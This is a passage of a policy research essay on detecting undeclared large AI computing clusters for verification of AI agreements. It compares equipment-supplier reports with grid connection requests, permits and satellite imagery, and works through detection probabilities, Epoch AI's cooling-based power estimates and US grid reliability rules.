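# What equipment supplier reports would add to grid records, permits and satellite images in finding large AI clusters

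## What are the sources, and what does it mean for one to add something?

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips at one site, networked to work together, with the power and cooling they need. Companies train and run their most capable AI systems on the largest clusters, so researchers have drafted rules, some for national regulators and some for treaties, that would require owners to report clusters above a set size. The usual unit of size is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). A hundred thousand draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). An undeclared cluster is one that its owner was required to report but did not.

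Developers of clusters that use that much electricity ask utilities for grid connections and apply for construction and air permits, and satellites photograph what they build. Some writers on verification also want reports from the firms that sell the transformers, switchgear, turbines and cooling equipment. Whether such reports would help depends on how much an authority could learn without them.

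### From the grid to the chips

Power reaches a large site over a high-voltage line from the public grid, or from on-site generators, often gas turbines. Power that need not pass through the public grid is called "behind the meter". A large power transformer, built to order in a factory, lowers the line voltage to a level the site can distribute. Switchgear (banks of heavy breakers) routes the power around the site and cuts off any faulty part. Smaller transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage again. An uninterruptible power supply, a large battery with electronics, carries the load until the backup diesel generators start. Enclosed metal bars called bus duct take the current to the racks, where the servers' own power supplies feed the chips.

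Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, chillers cool the air or liquid for reuse, and cooling towers or large fans release the heat outdoors.

Compute Law Blog, an unsigned site without much authority, lists most of this equipment as items a builder must order far ahead because they take months or years to make. Suppliers are of interest mainly because an order may exist well before there is much to photograph.

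Little of the equipment is specific to AI, though, and it gets more ordinary as a cluster shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the cooling needed at different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants, which look odd on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the designer would more likely choose air-cooled chillers like those used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with standard air-conditioning units.

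Each source shows a different part of this chain. A grid request records how many megawatts an applicant wants, where and from when, but the applicant may be a developer whose eventual tenant the file doesn't name. A construction permit ties a building to an address. An air permit covers the equipment that burns fuel on the site, so it can reveal turbines and diesel generators. Epoch AI, an institute that maps large data centers, reports in its *Methodology* that a permit document often gives a precise address when a search of published images has failed.

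Satellite images show what is on the ground on a given day. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. A series of images also shows when the land was cleared, when the roofs went on and when construction ended. Images don't show who uses a building. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not tell its analysts who uses it and how much.

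In a supplier report, an equipment maker or seller would tell an authority what a customer ordered, who the customer was, and where the equipment was meant to go. The weakness of these reports is that the buyer named on the purchase order may be a utility, a contractor or a developer rather than the cluster's operator, and the delivery address may be a warehouse. The other three sources exist because utilities need to plan, councils need to approve buildings and satellite firms sell images, but supplier reports would exist only if somebody required or persuaded suppliers to file them.

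### Where the proposal comes from

The idea came from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties and sketches how similar methods could track AI chips. One nuclear method is procurement monitoring, in which intelligence agencies watch trade in relevant equipment through human sources, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence, because a purchase can suggest an intention to build a weapon. The 2015 deal with Iran was a special case that relied partly on a duty to report purchases. In an appendix, Baker proposes that monitoring the procurement of equipment "used for building and operating data centers" could help detect undeclared data centers, alongside satellites and inspections of suspect places. He states that the appendix is not a policy suggestion and is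 meant to show that methods with a historical record could work.

Two years later Baker, by then at the research organisation RAND, returned to the subject with four co-authors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists "Information from data center suppliers" among the ways to find hidden sites, and includes both public statements and documents that suppliers disclose privately. It gives its reason in one sentence, which is that data centers have many specialised components besides chips, and cites *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry. The paper places supplier information among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are methods that are too limited in scope to verify anything alone or that a determined violator could clearly get around. Satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters are in the same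 category, so the label is a milder criticism than it sounds.

Others have proposed similar ideas. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching customs data for unusual movements of critical hardware, equipment and raw materials, with AI chips as their main example. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, adapts anti-money-laundering checks to track purchases of racks, cooling and generators alongside building permits and grid requests. Its writer acknowledges that the list of places to look came from a chatbot. The draft treaty in Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would check declarations against chip sales records, satellite and aerial images, and electricity data.

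Still, the idea of using supplier reports has had little scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into tables. Their table on finding hidden capacity has rows for satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and even monitoring researchers' employment, but none for equipment suppliers, although one of the eight proposals is by Baker and colleagues.

### What it means to add something

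The marginal value of a source is what it changes once the existing sources are in use. Supplier reports could help the authority find a cluster it would otherwise have missed, find one earlier, or rule out a suspect site that is actually something else, such as a paper mill. They could also change its decisions about where to look, whom to question or whether to act.

A source can add evidence about what a site is for without having helped to find it, as a nuclear case in Baker's footnotes illustrates. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the end use as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had stopped the deliveries after Israel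 destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA came to regard as very likely a secret reactor. The IAEA learned of the site from Western intelligence agencies, not from the purchase records, but the records made Syria's innocent explanation less believable.

For the number of extra sites there is a simple formula:

extra detection = (share of sites that the existing sources miss) × (chance that a supplier report catches a site, given that the existing sources missed it)

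If E means that the existing sources find the site and R means that a supplier report catches it, this is P(not E) × P(R | not E). The product can't be larger than the first term, so if the existing sources miss a tenth of the sites, even a perfect new source can add only that tenth.

The second term is the one that people tend to get wrong, usually by putting in P(R), the share of all sites that reports would catch. Take a hypothetical country with 20 undeclared sites, of which the existing sources find 90%. That leaves 2. Suppose that supplier reports, taken alone, would catch 70% of all 20 sites, which sounds like a strong source. The tempting sum is 70% of 2, or 1.4 extra sites. But suppose that among the sites which the existing sources missed, reports catch only 30%. Then they add 0.6 of a site, and total detection rises from 90% to 93% instead of 97%. Reports still catch 14 sites in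 all; on average 13.4 of them are sites that the authority knew about anyway. (Those 13.4 are not worthless if the report arrives a year before the satellite image does. The formula counts sites and ignores dates.)

Engineers who look for faults in software have met the same problem. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) credits each technique only with the faults that earlier techniques missed, and notes that analysts often ignore dependencies between techniques.

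### Why the misses overlap

The figure falls from 70% to 30% because a site that the existing sources missed is probably small or has a careful owner, and either of these makes it harder to find by other means too.

For example, suppose the owners of 16 of the 20 hypothetical sites make no real effort to hide them, and the owners of the other 4 do. Suppose also that the existing sources find all 16 open sites and half of the 4 careful ones, while supplier reports catch 80% of the open sites and 30% of the careful ones.

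| Owners | Sites | Existing sources find | Supplier reports catch | Existing sources miss | Reports catch among the missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16 | 16 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| All | 20 | 18 | 14 | 2 | 0.6 |

The totals are still 90% and 70%. Within each group the two kinds of evidence are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Across the whole country they are strongly correlated, because the easy sites are easy to find with either kind of evidence and the only sites left over belong to careful owners.

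Smaller facilities are harder to find even when nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as a facility gets smaller, its cooling looks more ordinary, its load blends in with those of other businesses, and it employs fewer people and attracts less notice. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers are so obscure that its search finds no news, rumour or existing database that mentions them, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. Equipment orders plausibly become less distinctive too, since a small site can use stock items that thousands of other customers also buy.

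Supplier reports also overlap with the other sources because the same method of concealment can defeat both. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could evade energy monitoring by putting a data center inside a power plant. Power plants also need large transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, so this would probably defeat supplier reports too. An owner who sets up a shell company to apply for permits can also use it to order the equipment.

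Some of the confusion arises because writers on verification use "independent" to mean either that sources have different origins or that they fail on different sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes images as an additional layer of independent information, meaning that they come from somewhere other than company listings, whose accuracy varies. An owner who falsifies a listing has not thereby falsified the image, but the two sources may still miss the same sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use the second meaning when they call power data and images independent, because a building that looks normal may still draw an odd amount of power, and vice versa. That is right for a disguised 10 MW site but much less so for a 100 kW site, where by their own analysis both signals are gone. Wasil and colleagues compare sources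 to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others, which works only where the holes don't line up.

Nobody seems to have measured how often supplier reports miss the same sites as the other sources, and assumptions from neighbouring fields vary widely. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems, defines a second reviewer's contribution as its chance of catching a fault that the first reviewer missed. Its model uses a factor that is roughly the share of one reviewer's misses that the other repeats. The factor is 0.90 or 0.70 for pairs with no diversity, 0.46 based on measurements of a panel of judges, and 0.05 for the most diverse pairs, a figure from an industrial safety standard. Of the 2 missed sites above, a new source would find 0.2 on average with a factor of 0.90 and 1.9 with a factor of 0.05.

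Hiding from one source can also expose the owner to another. On-site turbines remove the need for a grid request but require an order from a turbine maker. Baker and colleagues note that a builder who goes underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few firms that have done it before, any of whose staff could talk. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that the steel hull needs pressure-vessel skills of the kind that 14 to 17 countries use to build full-sized submarines. The shore cable needs one of about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cable.

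In such a case P(R | not E) could exceed P(R). But this would require a different list of suppliers, because the proposal doesn't usually include shipyards and cable layers. Teague and colleagues also judge an underwater site a less likely way to evade a treaty than an underground site or one disguised as a factory. The transformer order for a site disguised as a factory would look like any other factory's.

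### Many flags, few sites

The calculations so far have counted only clusters that exist, but most supplier reports would concern something else. Suppose, again hypothetically, that suppliers report 4,000 orders in a year, each for a different site, and that 5 of those sites are undeclared. Suppose also that analysts have a respectable rule for spotting suspicious orders, which flags 80% of the 5 and only 5% of the rest. The rule would produce 4 true flags and about 200 false ones (5% of 3,995), so a flagged order would have about a one in 51 chance of leading to an undeclared site.

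Most flags are false because the rule is applied to 3,995 innocent sites. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would still leave 40 false flags for every 4 true ones. In practice, too, there are many innocent sites that resemble large AI clusters. Pilz and Heim estimate, with 70% confidence, that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten add other customers with a heavy, steady load: smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

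Still, any given order had a one in 800 chance of serving an undeclared site before the rule was applied, and the rule multiplies those odds by 16 for a flagged order. That is far too little evidence to accuse anyone, but enough to choose where to point a satellite. Baker compares the general strategy to epidemiology, where laboratories run cheap tests on pooled samples from many people, then use the precise, expensive test on the people the pool singles out. Similarly, cheap methods that are prone to false alarms can pick the places to check before costly, reliable ones are used to confirm what is there.

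Suppose an analyst then looks at images of all 204 flagged sites, and the images appear to confirm nine in ten of the true sites and, wrongly, one in ten of the others. About 3.6 true sites and 20 false ones remain, so a visit to any one of them has about a 15% chance of finding a true site. Pairing the sources can also reveal what neither would show alone. A large cooling order is normal for a big office block, and a plain 2,000-square-metre shed is normal anywhere, but a large cooling order for such a shed is strange. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones.

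### When a signal is worth nothing

Decision theorists have studied the fourth effect, the changed decision. They define the value of information as the expected result of acting with a signal minus the expected result of acting without it. If the action would be the same either way, that value is zero, no matter how accurate the signal is.

Suppose, using invented prices, that an inspection costs 1 unit and finding an undeclared cluster is worth 20. An authority should then inspect any site where the chance of finding one is above 5%. A flagged order has only about a 2% chance, so if inspection is the only possible response, the supplier reports are worth nothing. A suspicious image of a site that no report has flagged raises the chance from one in 800 to about 1%, which is also too low. A flag and a suspicious image together raise it to 15%, which justifies an inspection. At 0.1 units per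 image, the authority spends about 20 units on images and 24 on inspections and finds clusters worth 72, a gain of 28 before subtracting the cost of the reporting.

Suppose the existing sources have already found 3 of the 4 flagged clusters. Taking those off the list leaves 1 true flag among about 200 false ones. After the authority checks satellite images, it can expect 0.9 true sites and 20 false ones to remain, so each remaining site has a 4.3% chance of being a cluster. That is below the 5% needed to justify an inspection, so the authority inspects none of them. The reports are as accurate as before, but their value falls from 28 to zero because the authority already knew about the other three clusters.

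Legal powers can have the same effect as prices. Intelligence agencies can send the IAEA tips about secret nuclear sites in any country, but Baker argues that these tips are vital only in countries that have signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places. Elsewhere the IAEA has very limited means of following up, and an accusation based only on another government's word would not be credible.

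## How much do satellite images and public information already find?

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centers using commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. By its own estimate, it has located close to half of the world's AI computing capacity, and it can usually estimate a site's power to within a factor of about 1.4. But most of its searches start from something a company, journalist or database has already published. An authority looking for an undeclared cluster may have no such lead, so it matters how much images could reveal without one.

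### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI gets its first leads from company announcements, news reports, other people's databases, social media posts and its own earlier catalogue of computing clusters. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times.

A lead may give only a county. In Madison County, Epoch AI's analysts looked through satellite images, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. A search for one site occasionally turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus complex in an Ohio business park, the analysts found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site that were new to them. This is the closest example in Epoch AI's account to finding a data center from images alone, and it happened in a small area that the analysts were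 already studying closely.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of plain boxes along the side of the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building with cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a huge building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, and that a substation next to a data center may serve another customer.

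These features help an analyst recognise a data center, but finding one is harder. The Federation's study, by a trained image analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's project, concludes that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings may look too generic. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the study. Imaging a province of 100,000 square kilometres once would cost $1.5 million at the lowest price and $30 million at $300 per square kilometre. A lead that narrows the search to 10 square kilometres would reduce the cost to between $150 and $3,000. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, but their ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show fans. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they still need people or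 software to examine the images.

### From fans to chips

Once the analysts have the right building, they count its cooling equipment. The cooling plant has to carry away the computers' heat, so its size limits their power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

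IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical power available to the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, and is between 1 and the peak PUE.

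One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, 144,480 gallons of water flow through the towers each minute, which by standard conversions comes to about 212 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers inside could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

Another formula turns power into chips:

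number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the power used by everything in the computer halls besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the two into one factor of 1.74. If each chip drew 1,000 watts (a round number for illustration), the Omaha building would hold between about 100,000 and 121,000 chips. To convert this to H100-equivalents, the analysts multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and divide by the H100's speed, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second.

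This last conversion depends on knowing which chips are inside, which images of a finished building can't show. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the building, what that company had been buying, and an assumed delay of three months between sale and use. The type makes a large difference. Epoch AI's figures work out at about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power for the Stargate site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and about 480 for a Huawei site in China. An authority that didn't know who owned a building could estimate its power correctly and still get its computing capacity wrong by more than a factor of two.

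### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, such as estimates from known chip counts. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between about 71 and 140 MW. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. Based on product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, although Epoch AI hasn't seen any that large in practice. The Federation of American Scientists gives the range of Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis as roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

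Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The analysts noticed this mistake because the estimate was so high, but they might have missed one that made a 40 MW site look like a 70 MW one.

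Other evidence narrows the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports and others from its own models, and it settled on 147 MW.

For a reporting rule, errors of this size matter mainly near the threshold. If owners had to declare every site above 10 MW, an error of a factor of 1.4 would still put a 100 MW site well above the threshold. The method also works on fairly small sites when the analysts know where to look. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page puts one site at 16 MW of IT power, and notes 17 cooling units already on the roof of another building whose shell was still under construction.

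### What 46% coverage means

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide, or 15% after rounding. By September 2026, the share was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. On 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

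Most of the other 54% is not hidden. Epoch AI chooses which sites to study and gives priority to the largest. It leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and adds planned ones only after construction has started. Most of its entries are American, although it accepts smaller sites abroad for geographic balance. The 96 sites it listed in late 2026 have 15.1 GW of IT power in total, an average of about 157 MW each. A university cluster, or a 2021 data center that has since been filled with AI chips, may be missing only because nobody at Epoch AI has tried to map it.

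The 54% figure is a share of computing capacity, not of sites, and it includes a great deal that analysts could find if they looked, so it isn't the "share of sites that the existing sources miss" in the formula for extra detection. To estimate that share, someone would have to take sites known from another source, such as a confidential register, and count how many of them analysts find without being told. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

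### A Chinese site without permits

Permits provide much of the evidence on large AI clusters in the United States. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, for example, lists regulatory filings among its sources. Its *Huawei Horinger* page, on a site in Inner Mongolia, lists satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and data on chips, but no filings.

The analysts still dated the site building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, two of which later got the amount of cooling that AI needs. By June 2025 Building 1 was complete, and some of its cooling fans had the coloured smudges that moving blades leave in a satellite image, so the analysts counted it as running. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so they didn't count Building 4 as running yet. They added it in May, when its fans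 were turning and cars were parked outside. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The power estimates agree reasonably well. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's work, reports that the cooling units on four buildings (the three above and one not yet running) imply 286 MW. Epoch AI compared that with the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. It then allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding development zone. Applying that rate to 286 MW gives about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW Epoch AI expects once all four buildings are in use.

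Huawei announced the Horinger site, though, and an official ceremony marked the start of work. The occupancy rate and one of the completion dates also came from published sources. The case is therefore good evidence that satellite images can substitute for permits once a site's location is public, but weak evidence about whether they can find a Chinese site that nobody has announced.

Thermal satellite images show more directly than blurred fans or parked cars whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel. According to SatVu, the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. SatVu is describing its own product, though, and the Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject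 for future research. Even if thermal imaging works as SatVu claims, it wouldn't identify an AI cluster, because a bitcoin mine that draws the same power gives off the same heat.

### Small sites

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that sorts satellite images, is the closest thing to a test of finding data centers by their looks alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

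The difference is mostly because small sites use ordinary-looking cooling. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so a chiller on a mid-sized building is not unusual. Packaged air conditioners, which are enough for a 0.1 MW site, are on 43% of commercial buildings.

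Some large sites are also hard to recognise. According to Epoch AI, the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that has no conventional central chiller plants. Its heat still has to leave the building, but analysts used to looking for rows of chillers might need to learn a new pattern.

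Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. In their view, one study can show that detection is possible at that size, but it can't establish the smallest size that anyone could detect. Other researchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

The 10 MW figure may also be too optimistic. A program that finds all 30 large sites in a sample could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Labelled images can include only data centers that somebody already knew about, so the hardest ones to find are missing from the sample. Even a program that recognises every data center could wrongly flag many warehouses and factories when searching a whole country.

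I would treat 10 MW as a rough guide for sites built openly.

This limit matters because proposed rules would cover much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several draft agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters above 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than a 10 MW site. Two other proposals would require a licence above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. They would ban clusters above 10^19 and 10^20, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. (These four H100-equivalent figures roughly double if the drafters meant 16-bit arithmetic.) Images could help enforce the ban at 50,000 H100-equivalents, but they would be almost useless for finding an unlicensed cluster just above the 500 threshold.

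### Sites under construction

Satellite images are better for tracking a building's construction than for identifying its purpose early on. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages an analyst can follow: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. The equipment that marks the building as a data center appears in the seventh stage.

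In the Federation's study of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, satellite images confirmed one company announcement and cast doubt on another. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder, announced a 100 MW project there and reported that work had begun. An image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August, so the report was premature unless Khazna meant something else by completion. Khazna also changed its target from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an initial phase in December 2026. The images were a better guide than the press releases to when the site would open.

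The earliest image in the study is from May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement. It shows two patches of cleared ground with vehicles, storage units and fenced yards. An analyst who saw it without knowing about the project would have had no reason to think of a data center.

The later signs give much more warning at some sites than at others. At Horinger, Building 4 was structurally complete apart from several cooling towers in February 2025, 15 months before Epoch AI counted it as running in May 2026. Other builders work faster. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. On a one-year schedule, the cooling units might appear only a few months before the computers start, so early knowledge of the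 equipment orders would be most useful for such sites.

If a site is already finished, the authority can still check old satellite images, which are easier to get than new ones. Analysts can often use them to work out when the building went up and what the inside looked like before the roof went on.

### Hidden sites

Everything above concerns owners who weren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if an owner does try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. I don't know of any experiment behind either judgement, and they describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. Epoch AI's database is little help in judging how well concealment would work, because the companies in it mostly announce their projects, apply for permits and put up buildings that look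 like data centers.

The best-studied exotic case is an underwater cluster. Teague and colleagues find that satellites would rarely detect the heat from one in operation, and that the best chance of finding it is during construction and maintenance. Maintenance would be frequent. They cite a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that was unexpectedly interrupted about once every three hours. Many common repairs have to be done by hand, so the owner of an underwater cluster would have to either keep sending ships or pay for a lot of spare hardware, and only a well-resourced state could plausibly manage that.

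Sales records give a loose upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, without necessarily knowing which buildings the chips are in. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred clusters of 10,000. Most of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to smaller companies that have nothing to hide.

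## What do grid requests and permits show, and what do they miss?

Anyone who wants tens of megawatts from the public grid must request them from the utility, often years ahead, and say where the site is. In countries where the authority can read these requests, they are probably the best existing source for finding large sites. They are less useful for finding sites that generate their own power, and they often name a company that won't own any AI chips.

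### What a connection request contains

The site's developer usually submits the request to the local utility. A typical request gives the location, the megawatts, the start date and a schedule of how demand will grow as the halls fill. Engineers at the utility, and at the regional grid operator for large sites, then study whether existing lines and substations can carry the load.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states, requires a study before a large data center can connect. In November 2026 PJM asked its federal regulator to approve a process that would take 12 months instead of two years, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Developers can clear land and pour foundations during the study, but the utility will still usually know about a site well before an image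 analyst could tell it from a warehouse, because the cooling plant goes in near the end of construction.

The utility will often know about a planned cluster before the equipment makers do, because a buyer needs the connection voltage and capacity to specify a large transformer. Some developers order equipment early and use it at whichever site gets power first. Those orders might come before the grid request, but they wouldn't yet be tied to a site.

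Few outsiders can read grid requests, because utilities generally treat them as confidential customer information and grid operators tend to publish only totals. An energy regulator can usually obtain them. An AI regulator would need a law or a sharing agreement to get them, and a treaty body would need the state to hand them over.

The name on a grid request or permit may not show who will use the building, either. Developers often apply through a company set up for one site, and they may apply before signing a tenant, when the utility can't know who the user will be. The user may remain secret even after the building opens. Epoch AI says on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from firms like Oracle and Amazon, and that the arrangement for a particular data center is sometimes secret.

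### Why the queue is longer than the list of real projects

A developer who wants one 300 MW site but doesn't know which utility can supply it soonest may request 300 MW from each of four utilities, because requests cost little. The queues then show 1,200 MW of demand for a 300 MW project. Other developers have no customer for the computing and request power for land they hope to sell with a grid connection.

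Grid requests can add up to implausible totals. In November 2025 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large customers for more than 220 gigawatts (GW), most of it for data centers, while the highest demand it had ever served was about 85.5 GW. PJM's figures are more modest because they come from a forecast, which discounts doubtful projects. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. In the same filing, PJM listed "speculative requests" among the problems it wanted to fix.

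Grid operators are trying to make speculative requests more expensive. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones, and all six proposed new ones. The proposals use similar tools, including upfront deposits and proof that a project is ready, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The terms differ by region. Developers who have to pay for each application will presumably file fewer spare ones.

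Phantom projects, which request grid power but are never built, are a bigger problem for people planning power lines than for people looking for clusters, who can rule out a site if satellite images show the land still empty after the requested connection date.

### The 2026 rules

Until recently, American reliability rules applied to the companies that plan and run the grid. The rules treated customers' demand as an input and did not regulate it directly, according to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). Data centers changed this because they can stop drawing power from the grid all at once. Their protection systems detect abnormal voltage, and PJM reports that data centers may switch rapidly to on-site backup generation even during routine disturbances.

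FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (July 2026) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to file mandatory standards for "computational loads" by 31 December 2026. FERC also expected NERC to file criteria by then for deciding who must register, and required a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC has proposed defining a computational load as power demand from information technology equipment "such as servers, storage, and networking hardware".

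The kind of event FERC was worried about happened six days after the order. A short circuit on a high-voltage line in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, cut demand on PJM's system by nearly 3,800 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM recovered within nine minutes, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. NERC's chief executive cited the event in August when he urged electricity companies to pass the new standards on the first ballot.

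NERC raised its size thresholds while drafting its standards. Its April proposal covered sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), with more than 1 MW of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In August, NERC (2026) proposed registering Computational Load Owners and Computational Load Operators, and raised the threshold to 50 MW and 100 kV. The threshold was unchanged in mid-October, when the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM then made separate filings to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

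Grid operators have drawn their own lines, mostly in similar places:

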